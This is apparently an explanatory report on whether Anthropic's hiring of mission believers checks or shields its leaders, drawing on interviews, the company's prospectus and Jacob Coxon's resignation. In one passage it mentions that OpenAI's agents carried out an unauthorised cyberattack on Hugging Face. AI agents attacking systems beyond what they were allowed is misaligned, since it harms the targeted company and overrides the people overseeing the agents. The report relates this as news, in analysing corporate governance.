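# Does hiring believers in Anthropic's mission check its leadership or insulate it?

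## The company, its strategy and the question about its staff

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now the company's chief executive and president. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to former employees, the founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of her sources also mention personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

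Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $100 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the prospectus. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance investors' profits against developing AI for the benefit of humanity, as the factbox *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains.

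The company looks for people who believe in that purpose. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founding statement of strategy, lists hiring among the things that its safety concerns drive, and its recruiters give candidates a culture interview about their values and their attitude to the mission. Choosing staff for their commitment to the company's stated purpose as well as for skill is called mission-aligned hiring. Its defenders expect such staff to hold the leadership to its word, while its critics expect people chosen for believing in a strategy to excuse whatever the strategy seems to require. The dispute matters more at Anthropic than at most listed companies because the founders together control a majority of the votes on most corporate matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force a change of course, which leaves staff among the few groups that might.

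### The race to the top

Anthropic builds a technology it considers dangerous because of a theory that Dario Amodei calls the race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a middle way between abstaining and rushing, in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so makes safety something AI companies compete on. The argument has four premises.

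1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how, so it matters who leads.
3. A leading company can set safety norms that its rivals then adopt.
4. Leading requires building frontier models (the most capable of their day) and earning the revenue to pay for them.

If all four claims hold, a company that cares about safety should build frontier AI and sell it. An employee could check some of these claims much more fully than others.

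The claim of inevitability is the hardest to check. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". A critical review by thezvi, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads the essay as affirming a commitment to racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless. Nobody at Anthropic can test what OpenAI, Google or the Chinese government would do if Anthropic stopped. The company's own releases also intensify the race that it treats as given. A commenter on a forum copy of the 2023 statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, guessed that the race feels out of the company's control from the inside, and argued that slowing it should be a top priority even on Anthropic's own assumptions. That is an outsider's guess, but staff would find it hard to separate the pressure they are under from the pressure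 they create.

Anthropic's staff can check only part of the claim that it matters who leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers change the size of the risk through their safeguards, their care in training and their willingness to hold a model back. Staff can see how carefully Anthropic does these things, but not how carefully its rivals do, except for those who once worked at a rival, whose knowledge dates from when they left. The claim that how AI is built matters is also weaker than the claim that Anthropic must build it first. Jasmine Sun of the *New York Times*, excerpted in The Week's *Anthropic*, attributes the stronger claim to Amodei, but his passage on safeguards and training supports only the weaker one.

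The evidence on whether Anthropic has influenced industry norms lies mostly outside the company. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development and release of more capable models to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks with similar features. In *Two Anthropics*, an essay for investors, the commentator Dubach points out that some of this resemblance may be parallel development by large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure, which makes the claim of influence harder to falsify than it looks. He proposes comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast frontier capability spreads, and thinks capability is currently ahead, though he offers no measurement. An Anthropic employee could see a rival publish a safety policy and still not know why it did so.

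Staff are best placed to judge the remaining premise, that Anthropic needs frontier models and revenue. In 2023 the company gave research reasons for it: the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, researchers need to see how those methods change with scale, and convincing evidence of danger would have to come from large models. A researcher knows whether an experiment needed the biggest model available, and staff can notice when a launch date cuts a safety test short. But the premise has since grown. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core business plan is now recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Needing to win is a much stronger claim than needing large models to study, and no experiment inside the company can show that coming second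 would not be enough.

An employee can therefore find out that Anthropic is carrying out its strategy badly far more easily than that the strategy is wrong.

The 2023 statement contains a condition for giving up the strategy. Anthropic described three kinds of world: an optimistic one in which existing safety techniques largely suffice, an intermediate one in which safety takes a major effort, and a pessimistic one in which the safety problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. In the pessimistic case, the company's job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic world could be sudden and hard to spot, and said it would act as though it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Staff who take the mission seriously can therefore cite the statement when they challenge their leaders,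 but it does not specify how much evidence is sufficient or who decides.

### Agreement on what?

"Believing in the mission" can mean believing that advanced AI is dangerous (agreement on risk), that Anthropic should build it anyway (agreement on strategy), or that the people running Anthropic can be trusted to build it (agreement on leaders). Much of the argument about Anthropic's staff goes wrong because people confuse these beliefs.

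Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) adds that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. An employee who voices alarm about AI in public is not contradicting the company's official position, so such alarm, even if sincere, is poor evidence of dissent.

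Jacob Coxon shares the fear of advanced AI on which Anthropic was founded but rejects the company's strategy. He resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the company was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. Nolan reports that on the day of the company's stock-market listing, Coxon was among more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters.

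Agreement on strategy also comes in degrees. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. He also gave AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and judged that no one, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so the company will evidently hire someone who publishes such criticism. This is one case, and an established philosopher may have more freedom to criticize the company than an engineer in their first job.

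Agreement on leaders is separate from the other kinds of agreement, as the founders' own history shows. They left OpenAI because they distrusted the people in charge, then built the same kind of technology themselves. With the listing, the public now faces a similar question. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) remarked that ordinary shareholders must have faith that the seven founders will always do the right thing. Employees have more evidence than shareholders because they see the leaders at work, but most of them also chose to work for those leaders.

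How closely mission-aligned staff are likely to scrutinize the leadership depends on which of these beliefs the hiring selects for. People who share only the fear have strong reason to watch the company closely. Those who also accept the strategy have less reason to question the decision to build, and those who trust the leaders as well may see a broken commitment as a sensible adjustment.

### Telling a check from an echo chamber

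In this report, an internal check exists when staff cause leaders to drop, change or justify a decision that they would otherwise have made. Justifying a decision is the weakest of the three, since leaders can easily give an explanation. An echo chamber is a group whose members repeat and reinforce shared beliefs, while challenges to those beliefs are rare or discounted. A company may have neither if its staff argue freely but its leaders ignore them, so showing that Anthropic's staff lack influence would not show that they think alike.

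Four kinds of observation help to tell the two apart, each with a complication.

Lively internal debate is consistent with staff either checking Anthropic's strategy or insulating its leaders from challenge. In an echo chamber, staff may often object to how the strategy is carried out, such as which tests to run, when to release a model or how much to spend on security, but rarely object to the strategy itself, or get no serious answer when they do. If staff check the strategy as well, some of them should be arguing over whether to build the next model at all, and leaders should be answering them on the merits. A lack of such arguments could also have an innocent explanation, since airline engineers seldom debate whether people should fly.

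**Whether decisions change after objections.** If staff check the leadership, some decisions should be reversed after staff object. But the order of events proves little unless we know what leaders intended beforehand. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace came days after Anthropic researchers had raised a public alarm. The two reasons it takes from his essay are AI's growing ability to develop more AI and a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out, without authorisation, on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Staff pressure is not among them. Perhaps the researchers persuaded him, or perhaps he and they were reacting to the same news. Staff influence can also be missed, because leaders who expect an objection may never propose the plan, and then there is no reversal to observe.

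If critics of the strategy leave while its supporters stay, the company grows more uniform whatever its recruiters do. If arguing from inside works, some of those critics should find it worth staying. Money makes it harder to tell why people stay, since nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, according to The Week. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said the value of their shares had almost no effect on their judgement, but conceded that other things did influence it, including their social surroundings, a secure high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge. Another participant recalled an argument that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something distorts judgement more than equity does. These are self-reports, and the employee granted that outsiders need not believe them.

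If it became clear that rivals were not copying Anthropic's safety practices, staff acting as a check would ask whether the company should still build AI, while staff in an echo chamber would keep believing it should and find another reason. A former employee, quoted in the *Washington Post* and again in *The Week*, described something close to the echo chamber. Many colleagues, this person said, believe they are building AI for all humanity and so think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power. On that view, it no longer matters much whether rivals copy its safety practices. This is one unnamed person's description of others, and holding a conclusion for several reasons is not a fault in itself. A fairer test is whether staff can name in advance the finding that would make them stop building.

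Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has tried to say when he would halt. In an interview that a commenter reproduced under Carlsmith's post, he stressed that he was speaking only for himself and declined to name a level of capability at which he would do so. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in it. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether other companies and governments would take a pause seriously or laugh and carry on. His answer is candid, and it makes the uncertain cases depend on how outsiders would respond, which an employee's inside knowledge does least to predict.

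Hiring believers in Anthropic's mission can check its leadership on some decisions and insulate it on others. Staff might delay a release or tighten a security rule without ever affecting the decision to build the next model. Those successes may even protect the strategy, because each fault that leaders correct is another reason to trust them with the decision to build.

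## What Anthropic's hiring process selects for

Anthropic's staff can question the decision to build frontier AI only if the company hires some people who doubt it and those people stay. The number of doubters depends on who applies, what interviewers reward, and how pay and shares affect people after they join. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from anonymous candidates and former employees, or from recruiters who have a company to promote. These accounts describe the interview questions much better than the answers that pass.

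### Who applies

Someone who thinks it wrong to build frontier AI has little reason to apply to a company that builds it, so even before Anthropic screens anyone, applicants probably agree with its strategy more often than AI researchers in general do. There are exceptions, such as Carlsmith, who joined while believing that no company had an adequate plan.

Agreement on risk is probably common too. Former employees told the *Washington Post* that Anthropic drew many people from effective altruism, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of the report. Members of that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, worried about AI well before most of the industry did. Other applicants come for reasons unrelated to either belief. An engineer who joined in 2021 recalled that people respected them more for working there.

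Dario Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*. He described the same routine at a conference in 2024. In a passage quoted by Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, he writes that rivals who hear this become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", though he is judging his own method.

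The request comes after the offer, so it screens nobody out, but it makes new employees part of the race to the top before they start work. That could make them better critics. Someone who joined because of a particular practice knows what to watch, and if Anthropic dropped it, they could show the chief executive the letter they wrote. It could also make them worse critics, because someone who has told a rival in writing that Anthropic is the more responsible company may find it harder to conclude otherwise later.

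### The culture interview

Every candidate has a culture interview. Recruiters used it even for back-office and policy jobs, according to a November 2026 *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios' *Scoop*, the fullest account of the questions, adds that the interviewer is an employee nominated for the task, with suggested questions but no complete script.

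Anthropic may reject a strong applicant because of the interview. Nick Lewis, who heads recruitment for its sales and marketing side, said that the company is comfortable turning away even top-tier candidates who do not "resonate deeply" with its mission. He was speaking to the venture capital firm SignalFire for its post *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), and a recruiter has reasons to make the company sound selective. But candidates describe the process in much the same way. The Information reports that most firms use this kind of interview as a quick check of basic social skills, while Anthropic gives it more weight and concentrates on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed.

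The best-known interview question concerns money. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer described a future in which Anthropic gave up on AI for the sake of safety and its shares became worthless, then asked how the applicant would feel about that. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Interviewers follow a loose script, which could explain the difference.

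The stock question tests whether candidates agree with Anthropic about risk and would give up money for safety, but it does not separate those who trust the leaders completely from those who distrust them. An employee who can accept losing their shares does have one less reason to keep quiet when safety and revenue conflict. But in the question's scenario the company has already decided to stop, and the candidate only has to accept the decision. An employee who acts as a check has to object when the leaders want to continue, the shares are rising, and the employee thinks the company should stop. A candidate who trusts the leaders completely could answer the stock question very well, since they would assume that leaders who gave up everything for safety had good reason. So could a candidate who distrusts the leaders and hopes they will stop.

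Anthropic's interviewers tell every candidate that the company might give up the work. Amodei repeated this in November 2026, in a passage that Fore quotes, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Staff who later argue for stopping can say that their interviewer raised the possibility first.

One candidate's experience suggests that answering the question well takes more than agreeing with the strategy. Writing on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing workplaces, the candidate said they had admitted that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They wanted to do the most good while building a lasting business, and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Yet Anthropic says it is trying to be something close to that, a company that does good and makes money. If the account is accurate, the interviewer wanted evidence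 that the candidate would put safety first when the two conflict. The account also shows how the question might favor candidates who know the expected answer over those who answer honestly, since giving that answer in an interview doesn't require giving up any money.

Many long-serving staff may never have been asked this question. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not originally part of it. Posts on Blind indicate that candidates were being asked it in 2025. In the early years, joining a small lab with an uncertain future was some evidence that a candidate cared about more than money. The company had more reason to ask once its shares were clearly valuable.

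Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. The question is not directly about AI, and a candidate could answer it well without agreeing with Anthropic about anything. It could favour people who have refused an instruction or reported a superior, which is useful experience for someone who may later need to object. It could equally favour people who found a tactful compromise, depending on which answers interviewers prefer.

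The assigned reading more clearly favours people who agree with Anthropic's strategy and leaders. One applicant told the *Washington Post* that the company had asked them to read Amodei's essays on good and bad futures with AI before the interview, according to Znews. The essays argue for a particular strategy as well as describing a danger, so a discussion based on them gives an advantage to people who find Amodei persuasive. Candidates can still read the essays and disagree, and companies often expect candidates to know what the chief executive has written. Once hired, staff receive bound copies of Amodei's 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI and attend all-staff talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* profile.

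The most quoted description of the interview comes from an Anthropic hiring manager, who texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot that the *Washington Post* reviewed and Slashdot quotes. The manager may have been consoling the candidate, and joking about a cult suggests some distance from it. Still, at least one person involved in hiring thought that the interview tested whether a candidate would belong. The text does not show whether belonging meant fearing AI, accepting the strategy or admiring Amodei. Znews concludes that Anthropic selects for absolute agreement with its chief executive's vision, but a joke and a reading list are far too little evidence for that.

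### Reference calls

An engineer who went through the process told The Information that, for many candidates, recruiters contact former colleagues and friends to ask about the candidate's character. These calls are harder to prepare for than an interview question about a stock crash, because a candidate can't easily control what a former colleague will say.

The calls test none of the three agreements directly. Which candidates they favour depends on the character Anthropic wants, and the company's descriptions emphasise both cooperation and truth-seeking. Lewis told SignalFire that the culture interview looks for people who will thrive in a "high-cooperation, mission-first environment", and the prospectus, as Sukheja reports, describes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment". If recruiters hear that a candidate once held up a product launch over a safety problem, those who care most about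 truth-seeking should be pleased, but those who care more about cooperation could think the candidate sounds difficult. Lewis also said that Anthropic's leaders make space for disagreement and that the company has anonymous forums for feedback, so it may want people who argue openly and then help to carry out the decision. Such a person could delay a release but would be less likely to refuse to work on the next model.

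### Pay, shares and pledges

Anthropic's first pay offer to a new hire is final, according to Axios. When Meta was offering some AI researchers enormous packages in 2025, Amodei also refused to match them for staff it tried to poach. He said that doing so would compromise the company's principles of fairness, TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports. In his view, Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission.

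Fixed pay should discourage people who always take the highest offer. We can infer very little from it about what recruits think of the strategy, because someone can accept a lower offer out of fear of AI, faith in Amodei or a liking for the work. Fixed pay also gives managers less room to reward favourites with special terms, which should make it slightly safer to disagree with them.

The people who turned down Meta gave up money, which seems like strong evidence of commitment, but they also kept shares in a company whose valuation was rising very quickly. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* puts it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $965 billion in May 2026. Nobody could be sure of that rise in advance, but an employee who expected Anthropic to do well had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one.

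When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders held more than $100 million each, according to Fore. Stakes differ widely between early staff and recent arrivals, but many employees would now lose a fortune if the stock went to zero, as the interviewer's question supposes.

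Wealth on this scale could make employees more or less willing to dissent. Those who have already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign, while those whose fortunes are still in the company would lose a great deal if it stopped building AI, which gives them a reason to find arguments for continuing. The company can learn little about how an employee will behave now from a culture interview held years earlier, when the shares were worth far less.

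Pledges to charity are supposed to weaken that motive. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the commitments of Dario and Daniela Amodei were each worth more than $17 billion the day after the listing, Freedom Bunker reports. The founders were still working out how to do it when the *Financial Times* interviewed Dario Amodei, according to the Spanish version of the interview, Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*. The pledge gives recruits a reason to trust the leaders, since it suggests they are not building AI to get rich. But donors still want the shares to rise, because a higher price means more money for the causes they care about, and they may find it easier to defend a profitable decision than people who would spend the money on themselves.

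On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, employees who pledge shares to charity also gain votes. Employees hold a special class of share that pays nothing but carries votes on certain matters, and the company distributes those votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged. The founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to elect most of the company's directors, only if employees vote with them. Employees could refuse, which would be a real internal check, but only in a dispute between the founders and the trust. If the founders and the trust agreed to build a more dangerous model, employees could not use these votes to stop them.

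### A worked example

Even a modest preference for believers can greatly change who works at a company. The numbers here are invented to show how, and are not estimates of Anthropic's real rates.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 accept the strategy and 300 doubt it. If the company hires 10% of the believers and 3% of the doubters, it gets 70 believers and 9 doubters, so doubters fall from 30% of applicants to about 11% of recruits. If 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters then leave each year, doubters make up about 7% of those who remain after three years.

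Now suppose the interview tests only concern about risk, and doubters are as worried about AI as believers. Both groups get offers at the same 10% rate, and doubters remain 30% of recruits. Their share would stay at 30% if both groups also left at the same rate, but it drops to about 20% after three years if doubters still leave faster.

| | Believers | Doubters | Doubters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
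| Applicants | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Hired, if the interview favours believers | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| The same group after three years | 60.0 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Hired, if the interview tests only concern about risk | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| The same group after three years, if doubters leave faster | 60.0 | 15.4 | 20% |

The change in the ratio of doubters to believers at each stage measures that stage's effect. The ratio starts at 300 to 700, or 0.43. A doubter is 30% as likely as a believer to get an offer, so the interview multiplies the ratio by 0.3. Each year 80% of doubters and 95% of believers stay, which multiplies it by about 0.84. At these rates, departures would take seven years to lower the ratio as much as the interview does. The same method covers people who never apply. If half of all qualified engineers doubted the strategy, and doubters were three-sevenths as likely as believers to apply,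 30% of applicants would be doubters before Anthropic had rejected anyone.

An internal check depends on how often a doubter is present. If doubters were 30% of staff and the company formed teams of ten at random, about 3% of teams would have no doubter. If doubters were 7% of staff, almost half of the teams would have none. Members of those teams could go for months without hearing a colleague question whether the company should build its next model, even though nobody had forbidden the question.

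The example leaves out people who change their minds. Suppose 5% of the remaining believers begin to doubt the strategy each year. After three years, doubters would make up about 19% of the group instead of 7%, with the same interview and departure rates. An interview cannot screen out doubts that people form on the job. Doubters can also become believers, and daily contact with persuasive colleagues would push them that way. Whether Anthropic has an echo chamber may therefore depend less on its interview than on how recruits' opinions change after they arrive.

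### How well the filter works

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to doubt that the company's hiring filter is working. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. This is one person's account of his opinion, and founders often think later arrivals lack the spirit of the early days.

Preparation makes the filter easier to pass. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaches or on practice interviews with engineers at leading AI companies, according to Axios, citing a Bloomberg report. The head of one coaching firm said that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if your salary then goes up by $200,000. This coaching also covers technical questions, but any serious candidate can prepare an answer to a question about a stock crash once it has appeared in the press.

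If Amodei's worry is justified, imperfect screening could leave Anthropic with fewer believers without adding critics. A person who has learned to recite the mission to get the shares may have no view on whether Anthropic should build frontier AI. They will not defend the strategy with much passion, and they have little reason to challenge it while it is making them rich.

The company has also grown fast. It had about 40 staff in April 2022, according to Financial Express, about 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja, and about 5,300 by the end of September 2026. At least four-fifths of the staff had therefore been there for less than two years. Employees can interview candidates after 30 days at the company and several stages of training, Lewis told SignalFire. Some interviewers may therefore be judging whether candidates fit a culture that they themselves joined only recently. Rapid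 growth could weaken the founders' standards as each group of recruits passes on its own version of them. It could also make the staff more alike, if new interviewers treat agreement with the essays as the safest sign of fit.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competitive pressure, the loss of senior people or rapid growth could cause it to drift from its mission, and that this could undermine its culture, according to Newmoney's Greek-language account of the document, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Companies list a wide range of possible risks in prospectuses, so the warning does not show that any drift has occurred.

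Growth also changes the basis for employees' agreement about their leaders. According to Freedom Bunker, the Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky once shared a San Francisco house where more than half of the founding team lived at some point. People who have lived and worked together for years have a lot of evidence about one another's character, although they may also find one another hard to criticise. Most of the 5,300 employees cannot know the founders that way, and have to judge them by their decisions and by the founders' own essays and talks.

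### What low attrition can show

Anthropic retains its staff unusually well. According to Freedom Bunker, the company reported 1% "regrettable attrition" in its prospectus for the twelve months to September 2026 and credited its culture for this. The term refers to the share of staff who left and whom the company had wanted to keep, which would be about 50 people at the September headcount.

We should expect few people to leave whether hiring believers produces a check or an echo chamber. If it produces a check, people who care about the mission stay because they can argue with the leaders and sometimes persuade them. In an echo chamber, they stay because they already agree with the leaders. Money could also keep people from leaving, whatever the culture. During those twelve months, staff were waiting for one of the largest stock market listings in history, and anyone whose shares would be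 worth more after it had good reason not to resign before it.

The word "regrettable" adds to the difficulty, because the company decides which departures it regrets. In the first year of the invented example, when the interview favours believers, 5.3 of the 79 recruits leave (6.7%). If managers had wanted to keep only one in seven of them, the company would report regrettable attrition of about 1% while losing a fifth of its doubters every year. This wouldn't require any dishonesty, since a manager may sincerely feel that a colleague who no longer believed in the work was right to go.

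An older retention figure counts everyone who left, whatever the company thought of them. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to SignalFire's research as TechRepublic reports it. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is too small to need a special explanation, although SignalFire's post with Lewis credits the mission for Anthropic's result. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, but the researchers said some of this movement was to be expected because Anthropic was the hot new startup.

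It is also hard to tell why the longest-serving staff stayed. The 17 people who had been at Anthropic longest were all still there when the *Financial Times* interviewed Amodei, according to Búsqueda. They probably include the seven founders, and all of them joined when the company was tiny, so they had both strong beliefs and very valuable shares to keep them there.

Outsiders would need to know how many staff doubted the strategy, how quickly those people left compared with everyone else, and what they said when they left to tell the two readings apart. Jacob Coxon resigned over the strategy in September 2026, the last month that the 1% figure covers. It is unclear from that figure whether Anthropic counted him among the people it was sorry to lose.

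## The public argument between critics and staff

Much of the public argument about Anthropic's staff concerns people who agree that AI could kill everyone but keep building it. For example, Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, and the next day a senior colleague who stayed at the company replied that Coxon was right about the danger.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs huge amounts of data. Mediafax's *„Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului* reports that he had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, a company known for its emphasis on safety. He was therefore the kind of recruit that mission-aligned hiring should attract.

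He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, but that his colleagues at Anthropic understood it well. The problem, he wrote, was that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). If he is right, a company can't protect itself by hiring people who understand the danger, because Anthropic's staff already understand it and carry on.

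The reasoning he attributes to them has four steps.

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone.
2. Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely.
3. If Anthropic stopped, less careful developers would build it anyway.
4. So Anthropic should keep building.

Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, replied that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

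Coxon rejects the conclusion. He doesn't need to claim that rivals would stop if Anthropic did, because a company has options other than racing or stopping alone. He wrote that rushing to solve alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, and he thought there was one. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American laboratories to agree to slow down, and preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. According to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

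Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company can build AI and press for a slowdown at the same time. Coxon worries that the belief that rivals are reckless keeps the race going. Mint reports that he warned against using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. If staff at every laboratory think the others are reckless, each laboratory's haste gives the others more reason to think so.

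Carlsmith considers a version of this objection in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody raced. On some theories of rational choice, Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop racing. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem determined to race whatever anyone else does, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. His reply depends on what rivals would do, which Anthropic's staff are badly placed to find out.

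Coxon's experience gives only limited support to his charge of irresponsibility. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would later make people cut corners or skip oversight steps. His complaint is therefore about the decision to build under such pressure, and he did not report any skipped safety test. He had also worked there for only four months by his own account, or six weeks according to some critics, as paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob*. A pretraining researcher so new to the company could easily have missed a compromise made by another team.

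### What agreement costs the leaders

Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the technology blogger paddo. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. paddo argues that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis and went on building.

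| | Coxon | Hubinger | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is advanced AI extremely dangerous? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Anthropic acting responsibly? | No | It is trying its best | It is the most responsible company |
| What should happen? | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban | His reply makes no proposal | A slower pace, without halting training |

All three men agree about the danger, but Amodei agreed with a milder criticism than the one Coxon had posted. He told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and was criticising the whole industry for moving too fast. Coxon wrote in his first post that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei repeated only the more flattering account, though Coxon may well have said both things, since the most responsible of several reckless companies is still reckless.

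Some of Coxon's supporters also read too much into Hubinger's reply. He agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but he did not endorse the charge that the company is behaving irresponsibly, and he came close to denying it when he said the company was trying its best.

The statement about human extinction in Hubinger's reply is poor evidence that he is independent of his employer, because Anthropic says much the same to investors. His admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence is better evidence. Anthropic's official response to the resignation, as paddo reports it, was that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Hubinger departed from that message when he added, publicly and under his own name, that those safeguards do not amount to a plan.

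That shows some freedom to speak, but Amodei could accept everything Hubinger said without changing any decision. The lack of a plan is a reason to stop building, but anyone who believes in the race to the top can also see it as a reason to keep the most careful company in front. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy, in which one man decided that this reasoning was no longer good enough to work under and the other decided that it was. To pressure the leaders, an employee would have to be more specific, for example by saying which model Anthropic should not train or what it must be able to demonstrate first.

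Paddo's claim that the leaders lost nothing by agreeing is too strong, because outsiders can use a warning that people inside an AI company confirm. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by pointing out that the technology's builders admit it could threaten humanity, and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Paddo says Sanders was already drafting the bill, so the posts did not cause it, but confirmation from current staff makes such a bill easier to argue for. Coxon and Amodei also agreed in part. Both wanted laboratories to agree to slow down, but they differed over whether a ban might be necessary and whether a private company should be making these decisions at all.

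Amodei justified his position in public, which is the weakest form of internal check. But he was answering someone who had already left, after more than 100 million people had seen the posts. We can't tell from this whether he would have answered an employee who made the same argument at work.

### A mission that could justify anything

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who has not invested in Anthropic, thinks the company's sense of virtue is itself the problem. With a "virtuous" mission, he wrote in a text message to Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, "you can rationalize all types of behaviors". Their August 2026 profile of Amodei for The Information, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, makes clear that he was accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it promotes rules that would protect its own position. He called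 it the most aggressive case he had seen.

Brad Carson, a former congressman, defended Amodei in the same profile as "extremely principled" and neither cynical nor expedient. Carson, who runs a political non-profit that Anthropic funds, had suggested keeping the company's donations anonymous, but Amodei insisted on disclosing its name for transparency. But proof of sincerity does not answer Gurley's charge, which fits sincere people best because, unlike cynics, they may not know when they are making excuses. Gurley seems to think that Anthropic's staff are sincere, since he said on a podcast that they believe they are "midwifing a deity", according to Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software—It's 'Midwifing A Deity'*.

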